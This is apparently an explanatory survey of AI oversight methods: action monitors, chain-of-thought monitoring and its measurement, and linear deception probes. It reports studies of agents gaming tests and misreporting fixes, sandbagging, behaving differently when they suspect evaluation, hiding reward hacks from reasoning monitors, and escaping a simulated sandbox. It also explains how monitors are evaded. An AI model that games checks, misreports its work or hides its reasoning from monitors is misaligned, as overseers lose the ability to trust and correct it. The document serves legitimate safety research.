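Kezendirane gives three scripted episodes, each with six orders, in which the agent's visible score is 100% but its real progress is 50%. In the first, the agent tries to complete all six orders and makes mistakes in three. In the second, it completes three and marks all six as done. In the third, it completes three and removes the others from the list. The log is enough to tell the first episode from the other two, but not to tell whether an agent that dropped three orders was cheating or confused about its task.

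Weak monitors make many errors even on questions that can be answered from the log. With one prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model caught 13 of the 14 real exploit attempts but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. With another prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only four attempts. Gemini did better, catching nine attempts with one false alarm, though 14 attempts are too few for a precise estimate.

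Serious incidents can be just as hard to interpret. During a UK AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A monitor should block the attack whatever the cause, but to fix the problem, the developer has to know whether it came from a mistaken belief, an excuse or indifference.

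### Late harm and long tasks

A monitor can block a dangerous command only if the danger is visible in it. None of the leap-year agent's steps is dangerous, and the harm may come months later, when somebody uses the function to calculate interest across a leap day.

People may respond slowly even when a monitor flags something. In an OpenAI report that Rein links to, an agent used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

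Long tasks make review harder too. Among the detectors that Quan and colleagues tested on all their sources, the four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two collections of multi-step tool use than on the other data, and their recall was 25 to 28 points lower. Those collections also differed in their tasks and types of cheating, so length may explain only part of the gap. More directly, Martin and Roger (2026), cited by Kezendirane, found that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, blocked the planted commands equally well in long and short sessions, perhaps because it judges each command as it arrives, from a shortened log.

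AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, lists whether watching actions will be enough among the main disputes between experts. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute has since found that recent models get past action-only monitors markedly more often than earlier ones.

A monitor's measured miss rate also depends heavily on the test cases chosen. In a UK AISI study, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), the miss rate of one retired OpenAI monitor ranged from 0.2% to 23%. The low figure comes from a news report, Faisal's *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (2026).

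### When the model suspects a test

Developers also watch actions before release, by putting a model in staged situations and counting how often it misbehaves. The count predicts how the model will behave in real use only if it behaves the same way in tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for signs of evaluation awareness in its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated behavioural audits, and a judge scored each one. The judge concluded that in 43% of them the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much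 this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so the figure alone doesn't show how far the test results were off. Reading only the model's text wouldn't show this either, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

Telling a model that it is in a benchmark can make it cheat much less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Anthropic models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A tester who always included the line would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats without it by a factor of about five. The experiment was small, took a couple of days and covered one environment,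 and peralice calls the work very tentative.

peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of such environments, where it almost never cheated in most of them. In some runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's account was so plausible that peralice at first suspected a faulty grader. The code told a different story: the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones actually there, and the difference was material. On an ordinary programming benchmark with a flaw that agents could exploit, which nobody had built as a trap, Fable 5.2 cheated as well.

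## Reading the model's written reasoning

Reviewers could not tell from the log of Kezendirane's order-checking agent whether it was cheating or confused when it dropped three orders, but its chain of thought might have shown them. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, UK AISI and elsewhere, argued that overseers should read this text for signs of intent. They quote lines that misbehaving models had written, such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". Another line, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", includes the reason for the action. If the leap-year agent had written that a real fix would take too long and that it would return whatever the three tests expect, a reviewer would have good reason to think that the agent did not believe its own report.

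Developers build a chain-of-thought monitor much as they build a language-model scorer for actions. The main difference is that the monitor also receives the agent's reasoning. Because the agent reasons before it acts, the software can hold each action until the monitor has responded. Korbak and colleagues suggest letting the monitor question the agent. They also note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the agent can easily try again. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, the company now monitors all tool use by outside customers with a counterpart to its internal monitoring, at "significant compute cost".

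### Why models think aloud

Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to think aloud from its tendency to do so. The need arises on sufficiently difficult tasks, where a transformer has to use its written reasoning as working memory. They add that people can understand this text by default. That depends on training rather than on the architecture, because models learn from human writing and so tend to use words in their reasoning as people do. A model could in principle give the words private meanings.

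The propensity is a model's habit of writing out its reasoning even when the task does not require it. A monitor that relies on this habit can still catch misbehaviour, but a clean chain of thought is weak evidence of good behaviour, since the model could have done the incriminating reasoning in its activations. The leap-year agent is an example. Copying three values from a test file into three `if` statements takes hardly any serial reasoning, so the agent does not need to write down what it is doing. A plan to get flawed code past several reviewers over a week would probably require the agent to use its written reasoning as working memory.

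Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, would require a model to write out its reasoning. They leave open whether all of them would, because as people give agents more high-stakes tasks, a harmful step may need little thought. They also say that nobody knows how much chain-of-thought monitoring has succeeded because models needed to write out their reasoning, and how much because they did so out of habit. This matters because a model with a reason to hide its thinking could stop writing it down if it didn't need to.

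Written reasoning can also reveal a bad goal before the model acts on it. When models pretend to have the goals their developers want, the pretence often appears in their reasoning. Written reasoning also helps developers find faults in their tests, such as a bug in the tools or a question the model has memorised.

### Reasoning that does the work, and reasoning that justifies

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the factors that shaped the answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of testing this. One way is to plant an influence, such as a hint at the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that hints changed models' answers without being mentioned in the reasoning. The other way is to edit the reasoning and check whether the final answer changes.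 Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with filler.

An overseer could try the editing test on the leap-year agent by replacing its remark about the expected values with a plan for a general fix and letting it continue. If the agent then writes a general fix, its code depends at least partly on the written reasoning. If it writes the same three `if` statements anyway, something other than the written reasoning led to that decision, and the text was closer to a justification.

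Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. Fu and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can be useful to a monitor without explaining how the model reached its answer. A justification that the agent wrote after settling on its patch may still mention the three expected values, which is enough for a monitor. Monitoring does seem to work better when the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues in which models had more difficulty evading monitors when they had to do part of the computation in writing.

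Reasoning can also do real work and give a monitor nothing. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make this precise. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output, and Y a property of the output, such as whether a patch special-cases the tests. Then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left-hand side measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output to someone who already has the prompt. The first term on the right is the part that concerns the property, and the second is everything else. Suppose the agent uses its reasoning only to choose variable names and lay out the function. The reasoning then helps predict the patch, but the first term is zero, so reading the reasoning doesn't help a monitor detect special-casing. Reading the reasoning as well as the prompt can raise a monitor's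 best possible accuracy by at most √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)). This limit has the same form as the one *Pando* derives for white-box tools, with a looser constant.

Anwar and colleagues split the shortfall between real monitors and the best possible one into two errors. An information gap occurs when the monitor can't tell from the reasoning what the agent will do. An elicitation error occurs when the monitor misjudges whether the output has the property it is checking for. Kezendirane's Gemini monitor usually described the padded order list correctly but still passed it, which closely resembles an elicitation error.

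Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models because these models have little ability to hide a message inside ordinary-looking text. A stronger monitor, more computation for it, or better instructions could then reduce the error. If a model did learn a private code, the information gap would matter more, and the best monitor would be the model itself. But an overseer would then have to trust the model's verdicts on its own reasoning, which may be hard to justify.

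### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Much of this research goes back to a study of reward hacking in coding agents that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. Monitors that could read the agents' reasoning caught more of the hacking than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. However, penalising an agent during training whenever its reasoning revealed a hack could lead it to conceal its hacks and keep committing them.

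Anwar and colleagues built a similar small environment that closely resembles the leap-year case. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to write short Python programs. It was given two tests and earned a reward for passing them. A third, hidden test exposed programs that only fitted the visible two. Another copy of Qwen monitored the prompt and the reasoning, and the model earned an extra reward when the monitor classified it as not hacking. The model hacked less for about 400 training steps, then learned to write reasoning that passed the monitor and went back to hacking.

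A follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), measured how little a monitor could detect by the end of such training. The researchers selected a version of the model that hacked in 86.3% of its programs. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of those hacks and flagged 2.9% of the other programs, so it flagged hacks less often than programs without them. The researchers used small models and had first fine-tuned them on examples of test-hacking so that the models would explore it. The result shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it would in a large model under ordinary training.

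Concealment also arose without any pressure from a monitor. In a mathematics environment, the reward came only from a checker that accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and the system prompt hinted at this flaw. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine, with correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. The same thing happened when the model had to translate theorems into the proof language Lean and the checker tested only the syntax. Developers therefore can't assume that the reasoning will stay informative just because they never grade it.

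Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make reasoning more monitorable early in training, but the improvement depends strongly on the training data, including its diversity.

Korbak and colleagues had listed several routes by which reasoning might become less readable:

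- Developers may reward the reasoning directly, for example for being short or inoffensive.
- With enough training on final results alone, a model may drift away from legible English, because nothing rewards legibility.
- Training an answer to look good may change the reasoning too, since the same weights produce both.
- If developers use a monitor to find and repair flawed training environments, repeated rounds may favour models whose hacks the monitor misses.
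- New architectures may let a model reason at length without writing.

Developers can avoid grading a model's written reasoning during training, but they have to check that they have done so. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought in some training runs and, after investigating, concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

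### Measuring monitorability

A developer who wants to notice a decline needs a number to track. Guan and colleagues proposed one in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), and Fu and colleagues describe the method. The method uses three kinds of evaluation, illustrated here with invented examples for the leap-year agent.

| Evaluation | What the monitor has to find | Leap-year version |
|---|---|---|
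| Intervention | Evidence that a change to the prompt or environment influenced the model | Researchers add a note that only the three visible tests count, and the monitor looks for its influence |
| Process | Evidence of a valid route to a correct answer | The agent produces a working function, and the monitor looks for the leap-year rule in its reasoning |
| Outcome property | A property that researchers label independently from the actions or output | Researchers run each patch on new dates, and the monitor has to say which patches special-case |

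Guan and colleagues run the monitor on the reasoning alone, on the actions alone, and on all messages together. The difference between the all-messages and actions-only results is what the reasoning adds for that monitor.

The score for interventions needs a correction, because the agent might have special-cased the tests without the note. Let p₁ be the rate of special-casing with the note and p₀ the rate without it. Of the special-cased runs with the note, at least a fraction R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ must have occurred because of it. Let TPR be the share of all special-cased runs with the note in which the monitor finds the note's influence. The corrected sensitivity is then

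TPR_mc = min{1, TPR / R}

Suppose the agent special-cases in 20 of 100 runs without the note and 50 of 100 with it. Then R is 0.6, so the note accounts for at least 30 of the 50. If the monitor detects the note's influence in 24 of the 50, TPR is 0.48 and the corrected sensitivity is 0.8. To penalise false alarms, Guan and colleagues multiply this by the geometric mean of two specificities. The first is the share of runs with the note but no special-casing that the monitor does not flag. The second is the same share for all runs without the note. If both are 90%, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

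Fu and colleagues show that the corrected sensitivity is an upper limit on what overseers want to know, which is how often the monitor detects the note's influence when the note really caused the special-casing. It credits all 24 detections to the 30 runs that the note caused. But as many as 20 of them could belong to the 20 runs in which the agent would have special-cased anyway, leaving 4 out of 30. The general lower limit is

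max{0, (TPR + R − 1) / R}

which here is 13%. So the true rate lies anywhere from 13% to 80%, and more runs would not narrow the range. The two limits meet only when the agent never special-cases without the note. Guan and colleagues published equivalent limits in October 2026.

The gap between the upper and lower limits can affect practical conclusions, such as whether training helped. When Fu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to explain itself better, its score on one group of tasks rose 12 points when measured by the upper limit but fell 6 points when measured by the lower limit. An overseer can avoid this problem by choosing interventions that produce behaviour the model almost never shows without them.

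Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask a language model to rate each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output). This check takes less work and requires no staged misbehaviour, but it can miss deception. In the mathematics environment of Anwar and colleagues, rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor raised average coverage from 2.1 to 3.3, while the monitor became less accurate because the model had learned to write fuller but misleading reasoning.

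The length of the reasoning also matters. Developers pay for every token, so they have a reason to train models to reason more briefly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to do this without losing accuracy. They scored each chain of thought by the geometric mean of its legibility and coverage. On a set of hard science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200. On competition mathematics, it fell from 3.87 to 3.63. These are small drops on a four-point scale, and the ratings don't show how many more hacks a monitor would have missed.

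### How much models can do without writing

The argument that models need to write out their reasoning weakens as they become able to do more within their activations. OpenAI tracked this ability in its November 2026 study of the model lifecycle by measuring how well models perform with no chain of thought. Performance improved as the base model's perplexity fell, meaning that it became better at predicting unseen text. Lowering perplexity is the central aim of the first stage of training, so ordinary progress makes written reasoning less necessary.

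Some architectural changes had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Each loop adds serial steps that the model does not have to write down. draganover wants every leading laboratory to publish how its models' unwritten reasoning changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

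UK AISI has found the same trend in its pre-release tests of models. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, and Taylor and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report that some are weakening faster than they had expected. To measure how well models reason without writing, the institute gave them mathematics problems, each rated by the time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing any steps. No model the institute had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes.

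Both figures are uncertain estimates. A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates the length of task, in human time, that Astra completes half the time without written reasoning. It gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour and a more likely range of 15 to 40 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's performance no longer varies between questions gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low. Even the low estimates are well above the time a person would need to special-case three tests. It is less clear whether Astra could plan a long act of sabotage in its activations, because 40 minutes of competition mathematics may not correspond to 40 minutes of planning in an unfamiliar codebase.

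### How well models control what they write

A model that still needs to write out its reasoning might learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Researchers call this ability controllability, and measure it by telling a model to omit something from its reasoning or to write the reasoning in a certain way. In March 2026 OpenAI found that its reasoning models struggled to follow such instructions, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models did better, and all the models did worse when they had to reason for longer.

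By September, controllability on OpenAI's measure had risen from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for its successor, Astra, with reasoning of the same length, according to the news site Forkast. When testers told the models to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's misbehaviour but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI says Astra can deliberately underperform without being detected and can sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. In its November study, OpenAI traces greater controllability to reinforcement learning and to training on text generated by other models.

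These results come mostly from tests that told the model to hide its reasoning. UK AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content on request, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures for how often models leave content out unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

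OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI says Astra is also less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor that raised those flags read the reasoning, as the company's internal monitors do, part of the fall could come from hacks that Astra no longer mentions. Labels based on task results, such as whether a patch works on new inputs, would separate better behaviour from less disclosure.

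An overseer who stopped trusting the reasoning could not rely on actions alone. Claude Mythos 5.2, when monitored only through its actions, escaped UK AISI's weakest simulated sandbox undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. UK AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

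### Training a model to stay readable

OpenAI expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models improve. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues reply that developers can train for monitorability in a separate stage after the usual training. They reward reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, whatever that output is. Rewarding the model whenever a monitor judges it correctly would instead need labelled examples, and the model could learn to fool that particular monitor.

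For each prompt x, the model produces n pairs of reasoning z and output o. The reward for pair i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

Here π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to output oᵢ after reasoning zᵢ, and |oᵢ| is the output's length. The second term averages the probability of oᵢ over all n samples of reasoning.

Suppose the leap-year agent produces four pairs, one of which contains the special-cased patch. If the patch has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three, the average is 0.35, and the bracket is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the patch is equally likely after all four pieces of reasoning, the bracket is zero, because the reasoning made no difference to the output. A model therefore gains nothing by writing the same innocent plan before both honest and special-cased patches.

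Anwar and colleagues add two safeguards. They cap the reward for chains of thought that are already among the most informative, so that training concentrates on the rest. They also penalise changes in what the model outputs after a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from turning ordinary words into a private code. Admitting to hacks and no longer hacking count equally as success under this reward.

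They tried this on the Qwen model that had learned to hide its hacks from the monitor:

| Training | Programs that hack | Programs that pass all tests | Hacks the monitor catches | Other programs it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after learning to hide | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for informative reasoning only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| The same reward with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

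Multiplying the hacking rate by the share of hacks the monitor misses gives the share of all programs that would be undetected hacks. It falls from about 85% to about 5% with the reward alone and about 17% with the penalty added. But the reward alone damaged the model. About two thirds of its programs neither hacked nor passed, and the monitor flagged a fifth of the programs that were not hacks. With the penalty, the model wrote more than twice as many correct programs and false alarms stayed rare. Most of the improvement came from the model hacking far less. The monitor still missed over 60% of the remaining hacks.

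The method also recovered some of the monitorability lost by shortening the reasoning. On the science questions, it recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, which the model had not trained on, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings. For models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded, it helped both monitors that read the reasoning and probes on activations better predict unsafe behaviour.

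A model might learn to collect this reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this in their earlier paper by telling GPT-OSS-120B, during training, that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases, and the reasoning stayed nearly as complete as before, so the researchers conclude that current models do not seriously exploit the reward. The increase in copying is still concerning, because a more capable model might work out how the grader works without being told.

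Fu and colleagues took a more direct approach, giving one copy of a model extra instructions to describe how a hint, a piece of evidence or a pressure in the prompt affected its response, then training a second copy to reason the same way without those instructions. They also tried reinforcement learning and a version in which the second copy learned from its own attempts. All three methods generally improved both the upper and lower limits of the scores on a separate benchmark, though not on every task.

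Even so, a model may not write down a hidden goal. The theory behind the reward assumes that the property being monitored can be determined from the output, as special-casing can. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis applies to properties of the computation or of the model itself, such as the model's awareness of its situation. An agent with a lasting goal of getting flawed code into a project could write reasoning that predicts every line of its patch without ever mentioning that goal.

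## Training probes on activations

An overseer who suspects that an agent has a belief or goal it never writes down can look for it in the activations. The simplest tool for this is a probe, which adds little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. As Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Lies*, a probe might also catch a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript. Most deception probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and treat a high result as a sign of lying.

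### Five steps from examples to alarm

The best-known method comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Cooney and colleagues later rebuilt it and described it in detail, as did Natarajan, Jain and colleagues in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026).

1. Collect contrasting examples. Each pair contains the same factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. In one copy the prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other a dishonest one. The researchers insert the statement as the model's reply and ignore the last five tokens, so the probe reads "The blue whale is the" before the sentence becomes true or false. The two copies differ only in the instruction, so the probe has to use whatever the instruction changed inside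 the model.
2. Choose a layer, usually near the middle. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, normally take the earliest layer at which a probe best separates held-out training examples. For Apollo's pairs this rule would have chosen layer 4 of an 80-layer model, so they picked layer 22 by testing on role-played lies instead.
3. Fit the classifier. For an activation h, the probe computes a score s = w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Logistic regression converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b until the training labels are as probable as possible. A quicker method sets w to the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one.
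4. Pool the scores. A reply has many tokens, each with its own score, and the overseer needs a single number. Apollo's recipe takes the mean.
5. Set the threshold on harmless traffic. Cooney and colleagues run the probe on replies to Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, and choose the score that 1% of the replies exceed.

### A probe in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The honest training examples average (1, 2) and the deceptive ones average (3, 1). Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives w = (2, −1). Setting b to −2.5 gives the point halfway between the two averages, (2, 1.5), a score of zero.

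The leap-year agent now reports that the bug is fixed. At "bug" the activation is (1, 2), which scores 2 − 2 − 2.5 = −2.5. At "now" it is (2, 1), which scores 0.5, and at "fixed" it is (4, 1), which scores 4.5. The mean score is 0.83. If the threshold is 0.5, which 1% of harmless replies exceed, the probe flags the message.

Agents often write more than three words, so the table adds 97 neutral tokens before the claim, each scoring −2.5. It also includes an exponential moving average, which starts at zero and at each token becomes half the new score plus half the previous average. The highest value this average reaches is the score for the whole message.

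| Pooling method | Three tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.83 | −2.40 |
| Highest moving average | 2.06 | 1.75 |
| Highest single token | 4.50 | 4.50 |

Mean pooling averages the probe's scores across tokens, so the agent can escape detection by burying its claim in a long message. Using the highest token score avoids this, but any harmless token in a long message can then trigger a false alarm. Each method needs its own threshold.

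The probe in this example could also go wrong. Suppose the first number is high whenever the prompt mentions dishonesty, whether or not the model is lying. The probe would separate the training pairs just as well, but it would be useless for detecting lies by a coding agent whose prompt never mentions dishonesty.

### Apollo's results

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on these simple facts and tested it on much more complex scenarios, including role-played lies, a model concealing insider trading, and a model deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations (sandbagging). According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging, which is surprisingly high given its simple training data.

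Apollo reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate, but Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled across all the harmless replies, whereas Apollo's written method first averages the scores within each reply. When Cooney and colleagues followed the written method, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROCs.

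The original probe also sometimes gave high scores to completely honest replies. Al Zami and colleagues cite Apollo's paper as evidence that probes can respond to scenarios related to deception. If the leap-year agent wrote that hard-coding the three answers would be cheating and then fixed the function properly, such a probe might flag it for mentioning cheating.

Even a probe that scored perfectly on these scenarios might add nothing to a transcript monitor, because a reader with the full log can often spot concealment by comparing what a model did with what it later reported.

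### Other kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and tested it on ten deception datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689, but it was only 0.374 on questions from the MASK benchmark in which pressure leads a model to contradict a known fact. On those questions, the probe tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while none of the other three factors explained more than 3%. Next they wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and white lies. The best single probe, chosen on held-out examples, raised the average only to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 types separately for each dataset raised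 it to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because they chose each winner by its test score. In a fairer trial on synthetic examples whose type of deception they knew in advance, the probe for that type beat Apollo's default in 12 of 16 cases.

Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations contained enough information to separate the labels, but the generic probe used the wrong direction to read it. An overseer who can label a few hundred of the agent's own runs should therefore expect a probe trained on them to work better than the generic one, at least while the agent keeps doing similar work.

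In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues built a larger test called Liars' Bench. Al Zami and colleagues describe it as 72,863 lies and honest replies, written by four open-weight models and divided into seven datasets. On most of these datasets, probes trained on instruction pairs had a balanced accuracy near chance when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms on ordinary instructions. An overseer most needs a probe when a reader could not infer the lie from the transcript alone. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors in this benchmark transfer especially badly in those cases.

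In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has already shown it can answer. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the benchmark's probe read layer 20 and had an AUROC of 0.12. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way at layer 40 and got 0.936, but it missed all 139 lies at the standard threshold. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks these lies above honest answers in the same dataset, whereas the threshold was set using ordinary instructions.

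Even the AUROC of 0.936 is less impressive than it looks. Of the 139 lies, 125 are claims not to know something, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every such claim has an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. Al Zami and colleagues also scored the replies along 1,000 random directions, and the top 2.5% of these reached about 0.926 or higher. A random-direction test takes little compute, and any overseer who reports a probe's AUROC should run one.

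### Lies that come from training

A model prompted to lie may differ internally from one trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested Apollo's recipe on both. On prompted lies, its median balanced accuracy was 0.85, and across 31 open-weight models it generally worked better on the more capable ones. On models trained to lie, balanced accuracy fell to 0.52. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked replies with some success, but its threshold was no longer well placed.

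They also tried their own probe, Did-You-Lie. After each reply, they asked the model whether it had lied in that reply, and the probe read the activation at the model's "yes" or "no". This probe kept more of its signal on the trained models, where its median balanced accuracy was 0.65.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had caused the drop by prompting a model without the fine-tuning to hide its belief about the user's gender. Apollo's probe still performed at chance, so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie, whether the lie comes from fine-tuning or a prompt. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning lowered its score on the trained versions.

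Results can also differ between models with similar training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which a blue team looked for models that its opponents had trained to underperform, or sandbag. Deception probes gave one of these models, Cedar, high scores across many evaluations, and the scores dropped when testers supplied the password that restored its full ability. Another sandbagging model, Oak, scored no higher when it was underperforming than when it had its password. The probes also raised false alarms on unrelated behaviours that the opponents had added as distractions. The opponents doubted that some of their models, including Cedar and Oak, represented their own behaviour as sandbagging, so a low score on Oak may not have been a mistake.

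### Obeying an instruction or telling the truth

von Klinski and colleagues looked for what the probes were responding to. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant would say. This is a broad definition, since an actor who speaks a character's lines isn't normally lying, but it gives clear labels.

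On Llama 3.3 70B, Apollo's probe separated the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. However, every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, so the label could be inferred from the prompt alone. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this clue by placing the true answers after the character prompts too. The AUROC of Apollo's probe then fell to 0.438, and that of Did-You-Lie fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

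In the shared setting, the true answer is the one that disobeys the prompt. To test whether this mattered, the researchers asked the model arithmetic questions and told it to answer in square brackets. They then compared the probes' scores for a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.170, meaning that it usually rated the wrong answer in the requested format as more honest. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below chance, and the exception gave reversed scores on other tests.

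An example from Natarajan and colleagues fits this pattern. The model was given the role of a Boeing spokesperson, with instructions to protect the company's reputation, and was asked whether Boeing had known about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, and Apollo's default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may flag truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

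They nevertheless conclude from the importance of the instructions that such probes detect an intention to deceive. But the instructions would also matter if the probes had learned to detect whether a reply does what the prompt asks, and the bracket test makes that explanation more likely, at least for Apollo's default pairs. This would be a serious flaw when monitoring the leap-year agent. The user asked for a fix and passing tests, so a message that announces both looks obedient, and a probe that tracks obedience could give the false claim a low deception score.

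To break the link in the training data, von Klinski and colleagues added questions whose prompt orders the model always to answer falsely, and included both false answers that obeyed the order and true answers that disobeyed it. Their new probe had an AUROC of 0.976 in the shared setting. It also scored 1.000 on the bracket test and two similar ones, as expected, since it was designed around them. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, Did-You-Lie scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.171 in the shared setting.

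### Looking for directions that transfer

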